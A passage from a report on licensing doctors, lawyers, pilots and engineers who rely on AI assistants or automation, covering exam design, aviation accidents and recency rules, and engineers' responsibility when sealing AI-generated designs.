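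Some boards have begun to require continuing education in technology. In March 2026 New Jersey's highest court ordered lawyers to spend at least one of their 24 hours of continuing education every two years on the subject. The rule takes effect in January 2027, and lawyers first report on it in early 2028. New Jersey Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Regulations of the Board on Continuing Legal Education* (2026) includes generative AI in the subject, along with cybersecurity, electronic evidence and the management of outside vendors, so a lawyer can comply with an hour on data breaches and learn nothing about AI. Lawyers certify their own compliance and don't have to pass a test on what they learned.

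New Jersey was the fourth state to require technology training for lawyers, according to LawNext's *N.J. Supreme Court Adopts Tech CLE Requirement* (2025). It was also the first state to consider and reject the duty of technology competence, a rule in 40 other states that requires lawyers to keep up with relevant technology. Most of those 40 states don't require training.

Medical boards could more precisely target training by tying it to what each doctor's practice involves. In California, general internists and family doctors must spend a fifth of their required continuing education on geriatric medicine if more than a quarter of their patients are 65 or older, according to FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education by State*. A similar rule for AI could require a radiologist who reads most of her scans with an assistant to take training on how it fails. Training is weaker than testing, though.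 The Pakistani doctors in the automation-bias trial had all taken a course on AI, and flawed advice still misled them.

Specialist certification is separate from the licence, but many hospitals expect it, and keeping it does involve a test. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) lets doctors choose between a long exam every ten years and a continuing assessment taken online in instalments, with no test centre. Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM* reported that 80% choose the continuing assessment, which is open-book. According to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026), the board's president, Furman McDonald, explained at a meeting in May 2026 that doctors may consult anything they would use in practice except another person, but may not copy whole questions and answer choices into an AI tool or anywhere else.

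The board's stated grounds for that ban are copyright and its code of conduct. The ban protects the secrecy of the questions but does not bar AI help as such, so a doctor who describes the problem to a chatbot in her own words seems to be within the rules. McDonald (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* that the board looks for leaks with statistical analysis and by monitoring AI tools and online forums, and that it had suspended a small number of the nearly 90,000 participants and sent a smaller number to a supervised exam. Statistical analysis may reveal that people saw a question in advance, but paraphrasing will be hard to detect this way.

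Certification for internists has moved towards aided testing at the stage of a career when unaided skill may be fading. A high score no longer shows how well a doctor would do alone, though the aided format is convenient and doctors disliked the ten-year exam.

### The arguments for each kind of test

Examining bodies mostly test unaided skill in entry exams, without arguing for it at length. A medical licence is valid in clinics with good software, bad software and none, so a board needs to know what a doctor can do unaided. The knowledge that lets someone work alone also helps them catch an assistant's mistakes. Teachers worry about how people acquire that knowledge. The Second Draft, a legal writing magazine, published advice to grade students on outlines, case charts and other early steps, so that they develop those skills without generative AI and teachers can measure them.

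Critics reply that unaided exams test people for the wrong job. Zoe Robinson (2026), who runs the education company Kaplan's assessments business, argues that teachers teach what examiners test, so exams full of tasks that AI can do will prepare candidates "for an obsolete workplace". Unaided skill is also not enough to catch the assistant's errors. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who would presumably all have passed an unaided exam.

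Fewer people argue outright for testing doctors with the assistant. ABIM comes closest in practice. McDonald told the May meeting that responsible use of AI may become part of ABIM's assessments as AI becomes essential to standard practice, but he did not announce a plan. Another argument, drawn from open-book practice, is that doctors should be tested with the assistant if they will always have it.

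When candidates take an exam with the assistant, it is hard to tell how much of the score is their own. If the exam used written cases like those on which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors using it, candidates would do best by copying the assistant's answers, and some people who know very little medicine would pass. An aided exam can distinguish between candidates only if it includes enough cases that the assistant gets wrong, and it then mostly tests whether they can spot the assistant's errors.

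Robinson would test baseline knowledge without AI and applied judgment with it. In medicine, examiners might score how a candidate handles an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, or whether the candidate catches what a diagnostic program missed. She would also reward "justified deviation", her term for a well-defended override. She sharply criticizes renewal, where a badge for attending a webinar counts as proof of competence, and wants repeated assessment throughout a career. Kaplan, which sells assessments, would gain from this. She concedes that most of the design work remains to be done and that examiners do not yet know how to keep such tests comparable across candidates.

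Testing error detection directly is the furthest advanced approach, partly by accident. Carolyn Williams, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, writes in AccessLex Institute's *Raising the Bar* (2026) that only one of the six kinds of writing task on the NextGen bar exam requires candidates to draft a document from scratch. In the others they mostly work on somebody else's draft. One sample question includes a draft complaint, an interview transcript and a procedural rule, and candidates must "find five mistakes in the complaint", locate and describe each one, and explain the correction. Williams argues that lawyers need the same skill to check AI-generated text. She adds that criticising a draft demands more understanding than rewriting it, because someone can rewrite a sentence without knowing what was wrong with it.

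CLEAR, an international association of licensing regulators, adopted principles in 2024 under which boards should ensure that licence holders can explain how an AI tool informed a decision and recognise when its output may be wrong. CLEAR left the method to the boards.

The sample question differs from real work because candidates are told that there are mistakes and how many. The danger with a real assistant is that a lawyer skims a polished draft without checking for mistakes. The question also gives candidates no chance to make a correct passage wrong, so it measures only one of the two rates that the previous section's error model needs. A harder version would mix flawless drafts with flawed ones without saying which were which. Even then, candidates would know they were being tested on catching errors, so they would probably do better than they would at work.

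### Two candidates

A board that tests candidates both with and without the assistant has to decide how much each score should count. Suppose candidate A scores 80 unaided and 88 with the assistant, and candidate B scores 55 unaided and 90 with it. B scores 2 points higher than A on the aided exam but 25 points lower on the unaided one.

Let u be the share of cases in which the assistant is missing or unfit for the case, and assume that in those cases each candidate performs at the unaided level. Their average scores in practice are

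A: 88(1 − u) + 80u = 88 − 8u

B: 90(1 − u) + 55u = 90 − 35u

A does better when 88 − 8u is greater than 90 − 35u, which means 27u > 2, or u > 2/27, about 7.4%.

| Share of cases without a usable assistant | A's average | B's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| 5% | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 7.4% | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| 10% | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| 20% | 86.4 | 83.0 |

In a working year of 250 days, 7.4% is about 18.5 days, and few hospitals lose their software for that long. But the assistant may also be unfit for a case while running, for instance if the patient has a rare disease or a kind of scan that was scarce in the training data. Nobody records those cases as outages, but they could easily push u past the threshold.

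Licensing boards, however, compare each candidate with a pass mark rather than ranking them. If the mark is 75 and the board applies it to the average, B passes until u reaches 43%. If the board requires 75 on each part, B fails whatever the value of u. The second rule seems better for a licence that allows its holder to work alone, because a good average does not protect patients who come in when the network is down.

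The example assumes that all errors do equal harm. Errors made without a usable assistant might do three times as much harm as errors made with one, because the cases the software can't handle tend to be unusual and serious. The threshold would then fall to 2.6%. If errors made with the assistant did three times as much harm instead, it would rise to about 19%.

Aided scores also go out of date when the software changes. After an update, A might score 89 with the assistant and B 94, which moves the threshold to nearly 17%. If the hospital then switches to a worse product, with which A scores 86 and B 82, A is the better choice at every value of u. B's results change more because B depends more on the software. An aided score therefore needs rechecking after each major version change, while an unaided score does not.

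Finally, the assumption that people fall back to their unaided level is too optimistic when the assistant is running but wrong. The British breast-screening readers did worse with software that had missed a cancer than with no software. B, who has less knowledge for recognizing a bad suggestion, may well score below 55. Either candidate's unaided score may also fall after ten years of daily use.

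### Licences tied to a tool

Instead of failing B, a board could license B to practise only with the assistant. British driving licences work this way. Someone who passes the test in an automatic car may drive only automatics, while a pass in a manual car covers both. Medical boards can already restrict a licence too.

Suppose the assistant is missing in 8% of cases and running but unfit in 2%. Under a conditional licence, B does not work the 8% and averages about 89.2 on the rest, which is better than A's 87.2 across all cases. However, 8 patients in 100 wait or see someone else. That may be fine for routine screening, but not in an emergency department at night or in a rural hospital that may have nobody else. The licence also does not help with the 2%, since B does not know which cases they are.

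A driving licence limited to automatic cars is easier to regulate than a professional licence limited to work with an AI assistant. Drivers can see whether a car is automatic, all automatics work in much the same way, and a car's gearbox type doesn't change during a journey. An AI assistant can fail during use or change overnight. A board would have to approve a specific product and version, as engineering examiners do with calculators, or set a minimum performance standard and require someone to keep checking that the assistant meets it. If the board approved a specific version, anyone licensed to practise only with the assistant would have to stop work after each update until the board approved the new one.

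Since 2021, learner drivers in Germany have been able to take the test in an automatic and still qualify to drive manuals if they have at least ten lessons in a manual car and show their driving school that they can handle it. A similar compromise for professionals would be an exam taken with the assistant, plus a documented amount of practice without it during training.

None of these schemes checks whether the skill lasts. A British driver who passed in a manual car in 1990 and has driven only automatics since may still legally drive a manual van. Pilots, by contrast, must meet recent-experience rules. The hypothetical radiologist is in the same position as the driver. She qualified by reading scans unaided, and her licence still covers unaided reading, no matter how long ago she last did it regularly.

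## How aviation licenses pilots who depend on automation

On a typical airline flight, the autopilot flies the aircraft from soon after take-off until shortly before landing. The autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer works out the route. An autopilot differs from an AI assistant in that it moves the controls itself while the pilots supervise. But aviation regulators have dealt with pilots' dependence on machines for decades, and two accidents exposed that dependence most clearly.

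### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators, in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected conflicting speeds, the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. (A wing stalls, and loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle.)

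The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand. The left-hand display showed a false speed for only 29 seconds, but one of the copilots pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flight limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea three minutes later.

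The crew held all the required licences and ratings, and the copilots' training met the regulations, but neither copilot had practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. BEA also criticised the cockpit because it gave no clear message that the computers had detected conflicting speeds, and because the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which could happen in a deep stall.

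BEA also questioned an assumption behind the aircraft's safety assessment, that a surprised crew will first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On Air France 447, the copilots could not control the flight path, so they could not diagnose the fault.

The second accident happened in clear weather. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high on 6 July 2013. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that does not control speed. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed. They realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away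 until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

Roger Cox, who led the operations side of the NTSB's investigation of Asiana Flight 214, said the pilot was experienced but "lacked critical manual flying skills", according to Time's *NTSB* (2014). Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reported that the board nevertheless ruled out the pilots' qualifications as a cause. The Flight Safety Foundation says the pilot had never before tried a visual approach in a real 777 without electronic guidance on the descent path. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to NTSB slides. The board also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately explained the autothrottle.

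On the Air France flight, the automation stopped working and an alarm alerted the crew. On the Asiana flight, it kept working, but in a way the crew had not expected. Hand-flying skill would have helped with the first problem, while handling the second required pilots to understand the automation and keep checking the speed.

### What pilots forget

Recent-experience rules, which require pilots to fly regularly to keep using their licences, are partly based on research on forgetting. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They retained their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls well, but their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise faults deteriorated significantly.

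Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines, with an average of 17,844 flight hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying without the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director (the on-screen cue that shows where to steer). The group still flew reasonably well with the autopilot and flight director off, missing 1 of 48 course assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments on arrival.

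The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abort, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults:

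| Fault | Checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter lagging | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The airspeed fault was similar to the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half did so four or more times, although almost all eventually worked out what was wrong. The researchers had told the copilot not to offer help, so a normal crew would probably do better.

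In a study of 16 pilots, the more often their minds wandered, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56) and the more often they set off the stall warning (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing lose the ability to do the same tasks themselves. But the sample was small, and the study had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it may be that weaker navigators simply pay less attention.

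A later study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), found a greater decline in hand-flying skill. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off altitude, while *Flying the Needles* measured average deviation from the ideal path. A pilot can become less precise for years before the errors count as dangerous.

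Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline transport licence.

Knowledge of the automation fades too. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report for the US Department of Transportation on work from 2022 to 2024, compared eight pilots who met the recent-experience rule with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. The pilots most easily forgot how the flight management and autoflight systems work and interact. Groups of eight are too small for firm conclusions, and the report says time away was not the only cause. But it does suggest that supervising automation is itself a skill that needs practice.

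### The rules that keep pilots competent

To command a Boeing 777, an American pilot needs both an airline transport licence and a type rating, a separate qualification for that model. Federal regulations (14 CFR 61.31) require the pilot in command to hold a type rating for any jet or any aircraft above 12,500 pounds. The test includes hand-flying an approach with an engine failed. Because it covers a specific model, a type rating is closer to a hospital's permission to perform named procedures than to a medical licence.

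Versions of an aircraft model often share a type rating, and 14 CFR 121.418 requires airlines to train pilots on the differences. A board at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the level of training required, from level A, which can be a written notice, to level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself.

The recent-experience rule for airline pilots, 14 CFR 121.439, requires three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type they fly within the preceding 90 days, which they can perform in a simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must requalify under supervision. The rule would not have helped the Air France copilots, because it sets no minimum for hand-flying at cruising altitude.

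Required simulator training fills some of that gap. Under 14 CFR 121.423, American airline pilots must practise flying by hand in slow flight, without reliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. They must also practise recovering from upsets and full stalls. Congress demanded stall training after a commuter aircraft stalled near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people. The FAA issued the rule in 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. The standard rules also require captains to complete a simulator check or training session about every six months, although many large airlines follow an approved alternative programme.

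Simulator practice helps only if it covers unexpected problems. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in airline training handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures.

The FAA also encourages manual flying on ordinary flights, but does not require it. It first did so in a 2013 safety alert, six months before the Asiana accident, and expanded the advice in Advisory Circular 120-123 in 2022. After the accident, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) urged Asiana to allow more manual flight both in training and with passengers aboard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages practice "when feasible" and advises airlines to consider weather, traffic,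 workload and the crew's experience first. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation at all times except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

Pilots may avoid practicing manual flying even when airlines allow it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey by Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant, of just over 20 airlines. Respondents said pilots fear that a slightly untidy manual approach will show up in flight data monitoring, the software airlines use to look for deviations. Nearly a third of the airlines admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand. The survey is small and its respondents were training managers, but the incentive it describes is believable. A radiologist whose hospital compares her results with the software's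 would have a similar reason to leave the software on.

The FAA approves a minimum equipment list for each airline and aircraft type under 14 CFR 121.628. The list specifies which items may be out of order when a flight departs, the conditions that then apply and the time allowed for repair. An airliner can often leave without a working autopilot, but the crew would normally have to cruise lower and burn more fuel, because the rules require automatic altitude control between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically.

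### An autopilot in place of a second pilot

American charter rules let an autopilot replace the second pilot on some flights. Small charter aircraft carrying passengers in cloud or poor visibility normally need two pilots. Under 14 CFR 135.105, however, an operator may use one pilot and an autopilot if the autopilot can control the aircraft about all three axes and the operator satisfies the FAA that the flights will be safe. The FAA can attach any conditions it thinks necessary. Aircraft with ten or more passenger seats still need a second pilot, and on scheduled commuter services the lone pilot must have at least 100 hours in command of that make and model.

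Under 14 CFR 135.297, a pilot authorized to use an autopilot in place of a second pilot must show during an instrument proficiency check that they can fly on instruments and handle complex air traffic control instructions alone, both with and without the autopilot. With the autopilot on, they must also do as well as if a second pilot were there to handle the radio.

This is almost the reverse of a licence to practise only with an assistant. Candidate B from the exam example, who scored 90 with the assistant and 55 without it, would fail. If the autopilot breaks before departure, the operator has to find a second pilot or wait for better weather. The permission also belongs to a particular operator with approved equipment, so the pilot cannot take it to another company as a doctor can take a licence to another hospital.

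### Who pays and who is blamed

Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. Using the autopilot does not reduce that responsibility. The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's licence, and federal law (49 U.S.C. 44709) lets it retest a pilot at any time.

Passengers usually claim against the airline. On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline liable for deaths and bodily injuries caused by an accident on board. Since December 2024, the airline has been liable for the first 151,880 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit) of each passenger's proven loss, a little over $200,000, whether or not it was negligent. Above that amount, it can avoid liability only by proving that it and its staff were not negligent, or that the harm was solely someone else's fault.

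Suppose a crash results partly from a software defect and partly from a pilot's poor reaction, and a family's loss is $1 million. The airline owes the family the full $1 million, because the pilot is its employee and the maker was not solely to blame. It can then try to recover some of the money from the maker. The family does not have to prove whether the human or the machine failed, which is the hardest question in a claim over an AI assistant.

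Families can also sue the maker directly. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how far blame can shift to the maker. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX on their existing type rating without new simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required those sessions. The MAX's larger engines changed its handling in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. The FAA set the differences training at level B, which pilots could complete on a tablet.

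Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

There was a case for blaming the pilots, because another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. That crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had assumed that any crew would treat the fault as a familiar emergency and respond within seconds. It had also left MCAS out of the manual, so a captain could hardly exercise final authority over it. The Indonesian investigators listed the crew's performance and poor maintenance among nine contributing factors, but they also criticised Boeing's assumption, the reliance on a single sensor and the missing description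 of MCAS.

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some countries. The FAA then required simulator training after all. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided on training, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Later that year it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in Ethiopia, and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. A Texas jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot charged, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the government's request.

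In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the crash of Air France 447. According to the trade magazine Airways, the court found negligence but no proof that it had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a summary of its reasons, the Cour d'appel de Paris faulted Airbus for providing no message about the cause of the failure and no stall recovery procedure, underestimating the danger of iced probes, and telling airlines too little. It faulted Air France for inadequate training and for mishandling its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash.

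The court's findings overlap with those of BEA, which had already criticised the training, the display and the handling of earlier incidents. But BEA investigates only to improve safety, and it states in its report that it does not intend to apportion blame. BEA had also recorded that EASA examined the icing incidents before the crash and decided not to make new probes mandatory. EASA's decision did not protect Airbus, because the court found that Airbus had underrated the danger and so kept EASA from ordering corrective action.

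Airbus (2026) is appealing, and points out that the ruling contradicts both the 2019 decision to drop the case and the public prosecutor's submissions. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that Air France also said it would appeal. France's highest court will review the law but not the facts. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reported that another Paris court imposed the same maximum fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair in September 2026 over a 2014 crash in the Sahel. The fines are trivial for companies of this size.

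### AI in the cockpit

Manufacturers have proposed flying long-haul cruise with one pilot at the controls while the other rests, and eventually flying whole routes with one pilot. EASA commissioned research on both ideas and concluded in 2025 that it could not show that they were as safe as flying with two. It called single-pilot airline flights "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. American rules require at least two pilots on every airline flight (14 CFR 121.385). An information paper for the 2025 assembly of the UN's aviation agency (ICAO, 2025) argues against such proposals because nobody has proved automated responses safer than two rested, qualified pilots.

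Medicine has moved faster on the similar question of whether software can replace a second professional. The Swedish mammography trial could test software in place of a second radiologist because screening finds cancer in several of every thousand women. Airline accidents are so rare that no trial of reasonable size could detect a difference in safety between one pilot and two, so regulators have to rely on simulator studies and engineering analysis.

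In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers two levels of AI, systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. It excludes systems that act without human supervision. Developers would have to show that their training data suits the conditions in which the system will operate, and that users can understand and supervise the system. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

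In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA separates AI that is fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and plans to start with the first kind in low-risk uses. It also advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate the system. In both the United States and Europe, therefore, the pilot's licence remains tied to a human crew, and the new work concerns approval of the software.

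### What other professions can copy

Aviation's rules depend on software that rarely changes. Developers of flight-control software follow a standard called DO-178C, tracing each requirement to the code and the tests that verify it, with stricter checks where a failure could kill. The regulator must approve significant changes, so the autopilot a pilot trained on in January behaves the same way in December. A hospital's AI assistant may change in that time, and its developers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour line by line. An airline pilot also usually flies one type at a time, while a doctor or lawyer may use several assistants in a day, and no licensing board could examine people on every product.

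Medicine could more easily copy aviation's practice of matching training to the size of each update. A hospital could circulate a note for a small change to its AI assistant and require supervised readings after a large one. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on the vendor to decide which changes are large, because the vendor, despite knowing the most about a change, also gains the most from calling it minor.

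Simulation should be cheaper in some professions than in aviation. A radiologist can read old scans with known outcomes at her normal workstation, with the software off or with errors planted in its suggestions. A lawyer could check a brief that contains invented cases. Surgery is harder to simulate. Simulated exercises would also miss some of the pressure of real work.

Incident reporting would transfer less easily. American airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and flight recorders preserve what the machine and the crew did. Federal law bars lawyers from using the board's conclusions about cause in damages suits, and a confidential NASA scheme protects many pilots who report their own mistakes. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but a missed tumour seldom looks like a device failure,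 and the hospital may not have kept the software's output. Reports also achieve nothing unless someone acts on them, as Air France's handling of the probe incidents showed.

The charter pilot's test and the minimum equipment list don't require stable software or an expensive simulator. A hospital could test each radiologist once a year on ordinary scans, with and without the assistant. It could also write down in advance what happens when the network fails. For example, urgent scans could go ahead with two readers while routine mammograms wait until the next day. The radiologist in the invented case had no such list, so she had to decide that morning, with the patients already booked.

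## How engineers take responsibility for work that software produced

Aviation regulators approve an autopilot before any airline pilot uses it, but outside a few fields, such as nuclear power, nobody does the same for engineering software. American states rely instead on a licensed engineer, who takes personal responsibility for a design by sealing it. The seal is a stamp, now often digital, with the engineer's name and licence number. Building departments generally won't permit a large structure without one.

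### The seal and responsible charge

Engineers may seal only work that they had in their responsible charge, which the *Model Law* (2023) defines as "direct control and personal supervision". NCEES, the council of American engineering and surveying licensing boards, writes the *Model Law* for states to copy, and some states add to it. The definition in the Alabama Administrative Code, for example, includes legal responsibility for the work.

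Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), an engineer has responsible charge only after meeting and documenting four conditions:

- The client makes the request to the engineer or to someone in the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervises the preparation of the documents and has input before their completion.
- The engineer reviews the final documents.
- The engineer has the authority to change them, and makes any necessary changes.

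A careful review at the end is therefore not enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, takes the same view in *Responsible Charge* (2017), which calls for the engineer to be active in the work "from conception to completion".

Plan stamping means sealing plans that someone else prepared without the engineer's supervision. Boards punish it even if the plans are sound, because officials rely on the seal as evidence that a qualified person made the engineering decisions. It also lets unlicensed people practise under someone else's licence. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes a case in the US Virgin Islands, where an engineer let his seal be used on land surveys although he was not a surveyor and had never visited the properties. The man who produced the surveys testified that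 a student had made the seal on a computer, and that "everyone does it".

### Applying the test to an AI-generated design

Suppose an engineer uses a generative model to produce finished drawings and calculations for the steel roof of a school gymnasium. If the school hired her, she meets the condition that the client request the work from the engineer. If a contractor instead generated the plans and then paid her to seal them, she does not meet it, just as she would not if an unlicensed drafter had prepared them for the contractor.

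Supervision is the hardest condition to meet. An engineer who types one request and receives a complete design has contributed little more than a client does. She has a better claim to have supervised the work if she chooses the loads and the type of structure herself, approves the layout before the software sizes the steel, and checks the steel before the software designs the connections. The model rules don't specify how much input is enough. Review and correction are easier to meet, at least formally, because she can read the documents and change them.

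An engineer who seals AI output has to explain whose work it is. The Utah statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets engineers seal their own work, the work of a supervised "employee, subordinate, associate, or drafter", and another licensed professional's work after a thorough review. An AI model is not a licensed professional, and the words for supervised helpers presumably refer to people. The simplest reading is that the output is the engineer's own work, like the output of a spreadsheet. North Carolina's rule is more flexible about helpers. According to the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024), the updated rule no longer uses the word "employee" and instead describes the knowledge and control that the engineer must have.

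The model rules contain a closer parallel for a design that arrives complete. When the original engineer is unavailable, or when someone adapts a standard design to a new site, a successor may take responsible charge by performing all the professional services again. The successor must build a complete design file, with criteria, calculations and building code research, but need not redraw the plans. The rules do not list AI output among these circumstances, but a board would struggle to bring a plan-stamping charge against an engineer who had done all this, which would mean repeating most of the engineering.

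### Hartford and Sleipner

For decades, engineers have sealed or approved designs that depended on computer analysis, and two well-known failures followed errors in the engineers' input.

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, a steel grid of about 300 by 360 feet on four supports, collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after some 5,000 people had left a basketball game there. Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineers the city hired to investigate, found that the computer model treated the compressed bars along the top of the grid as braced every 15 feet, but the bars at the outer edges were effectively braced only every 30 feet. The designers had also underestimated the roof's own weight by about 20%.

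A long, thin bar under compression buckles at a load of roughly

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar, and L is the distance between braces. Doubling L cuts the load the bar can carry to a quarter. An engineer could have done this calculation for one outer bar in a few minutes, but only after comparing the model with the drawings and noticing that the braces were missing. There was also a physical warning. During construction the roof sagged about twice as far as the computer had predicted, and the engineers replied that such differences were to be expected from simplified calculations. Several firms had shared the work under separate contracts, and the parties settled out of court about six years later, so no court decided who was to blame.

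Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform whose concrete base sank in a fjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991, while the crew was lowering it into the water for a test. Everyone on board escaped, and the total loss was about $700 million. The base was a cluster of hollow cylinders, with small triangular gaps between them that were open to the sea. The designers used finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. Their pieces were too coarse and too distorted around the gaps, so the analysis understated the shear stresses in the walls there by about 47%. The steel reinforcement there was also too short. A wall cracked at a depth of about 65 metres, and a more careful analysis afterwards predicted failure at 62 metres.

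Here the hand check needs only the water pressure and the width of the wall. At 65 metres the pressure is about 0.65 meganewtons per square metre. A wall about 4 metres wide passes half its load to each edge, or 0.65 × 4 ÷ 2 = 1.3 meganewtons for each metre of height. An analysis that understated this by 47% would give about 0.7. A more refined computer model could not justify the lower figure, because the two edges together must carry the full water load.

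Responsibility for the design lay with the contractor, Norwegian Contractors, not with the supplier of the analysis program, which had correctly solved a poor model. The contractor's engineers then designed most of the replacement using hand-calculation methods from two decades earlier, rather than wait for new computer results.

In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change that doubled the load on some connections, and the engineering firm approved the drawings without calculating the effect. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the firm's head, who had sealed the plans, and a state appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. The firm's head had left the details to others, but the court held that he could not delegate the responsibility that came with his seal. An engineer who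 leaves the design of a connection to an AI model would have an even weaker excuse, because the model holds no licence.

### NSPE's opinion on AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI in Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer who is better at design than writing and whose mentor, who used to review the drafts, has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure on the same site. Engineer A enters the client's information into open-source AI software to draft the report, and uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool for the plans.

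Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but only skims the plans. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject, and the thorough review kept the report under the engineer's direction and control, much as it would have if an intern had written the draft. But Engineer A had not cited the technical sources and had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the board compared to placing it in the public domain. That comparison fits a public website better than open-source software, which a firm can run on its own computers without sending data anywhere.

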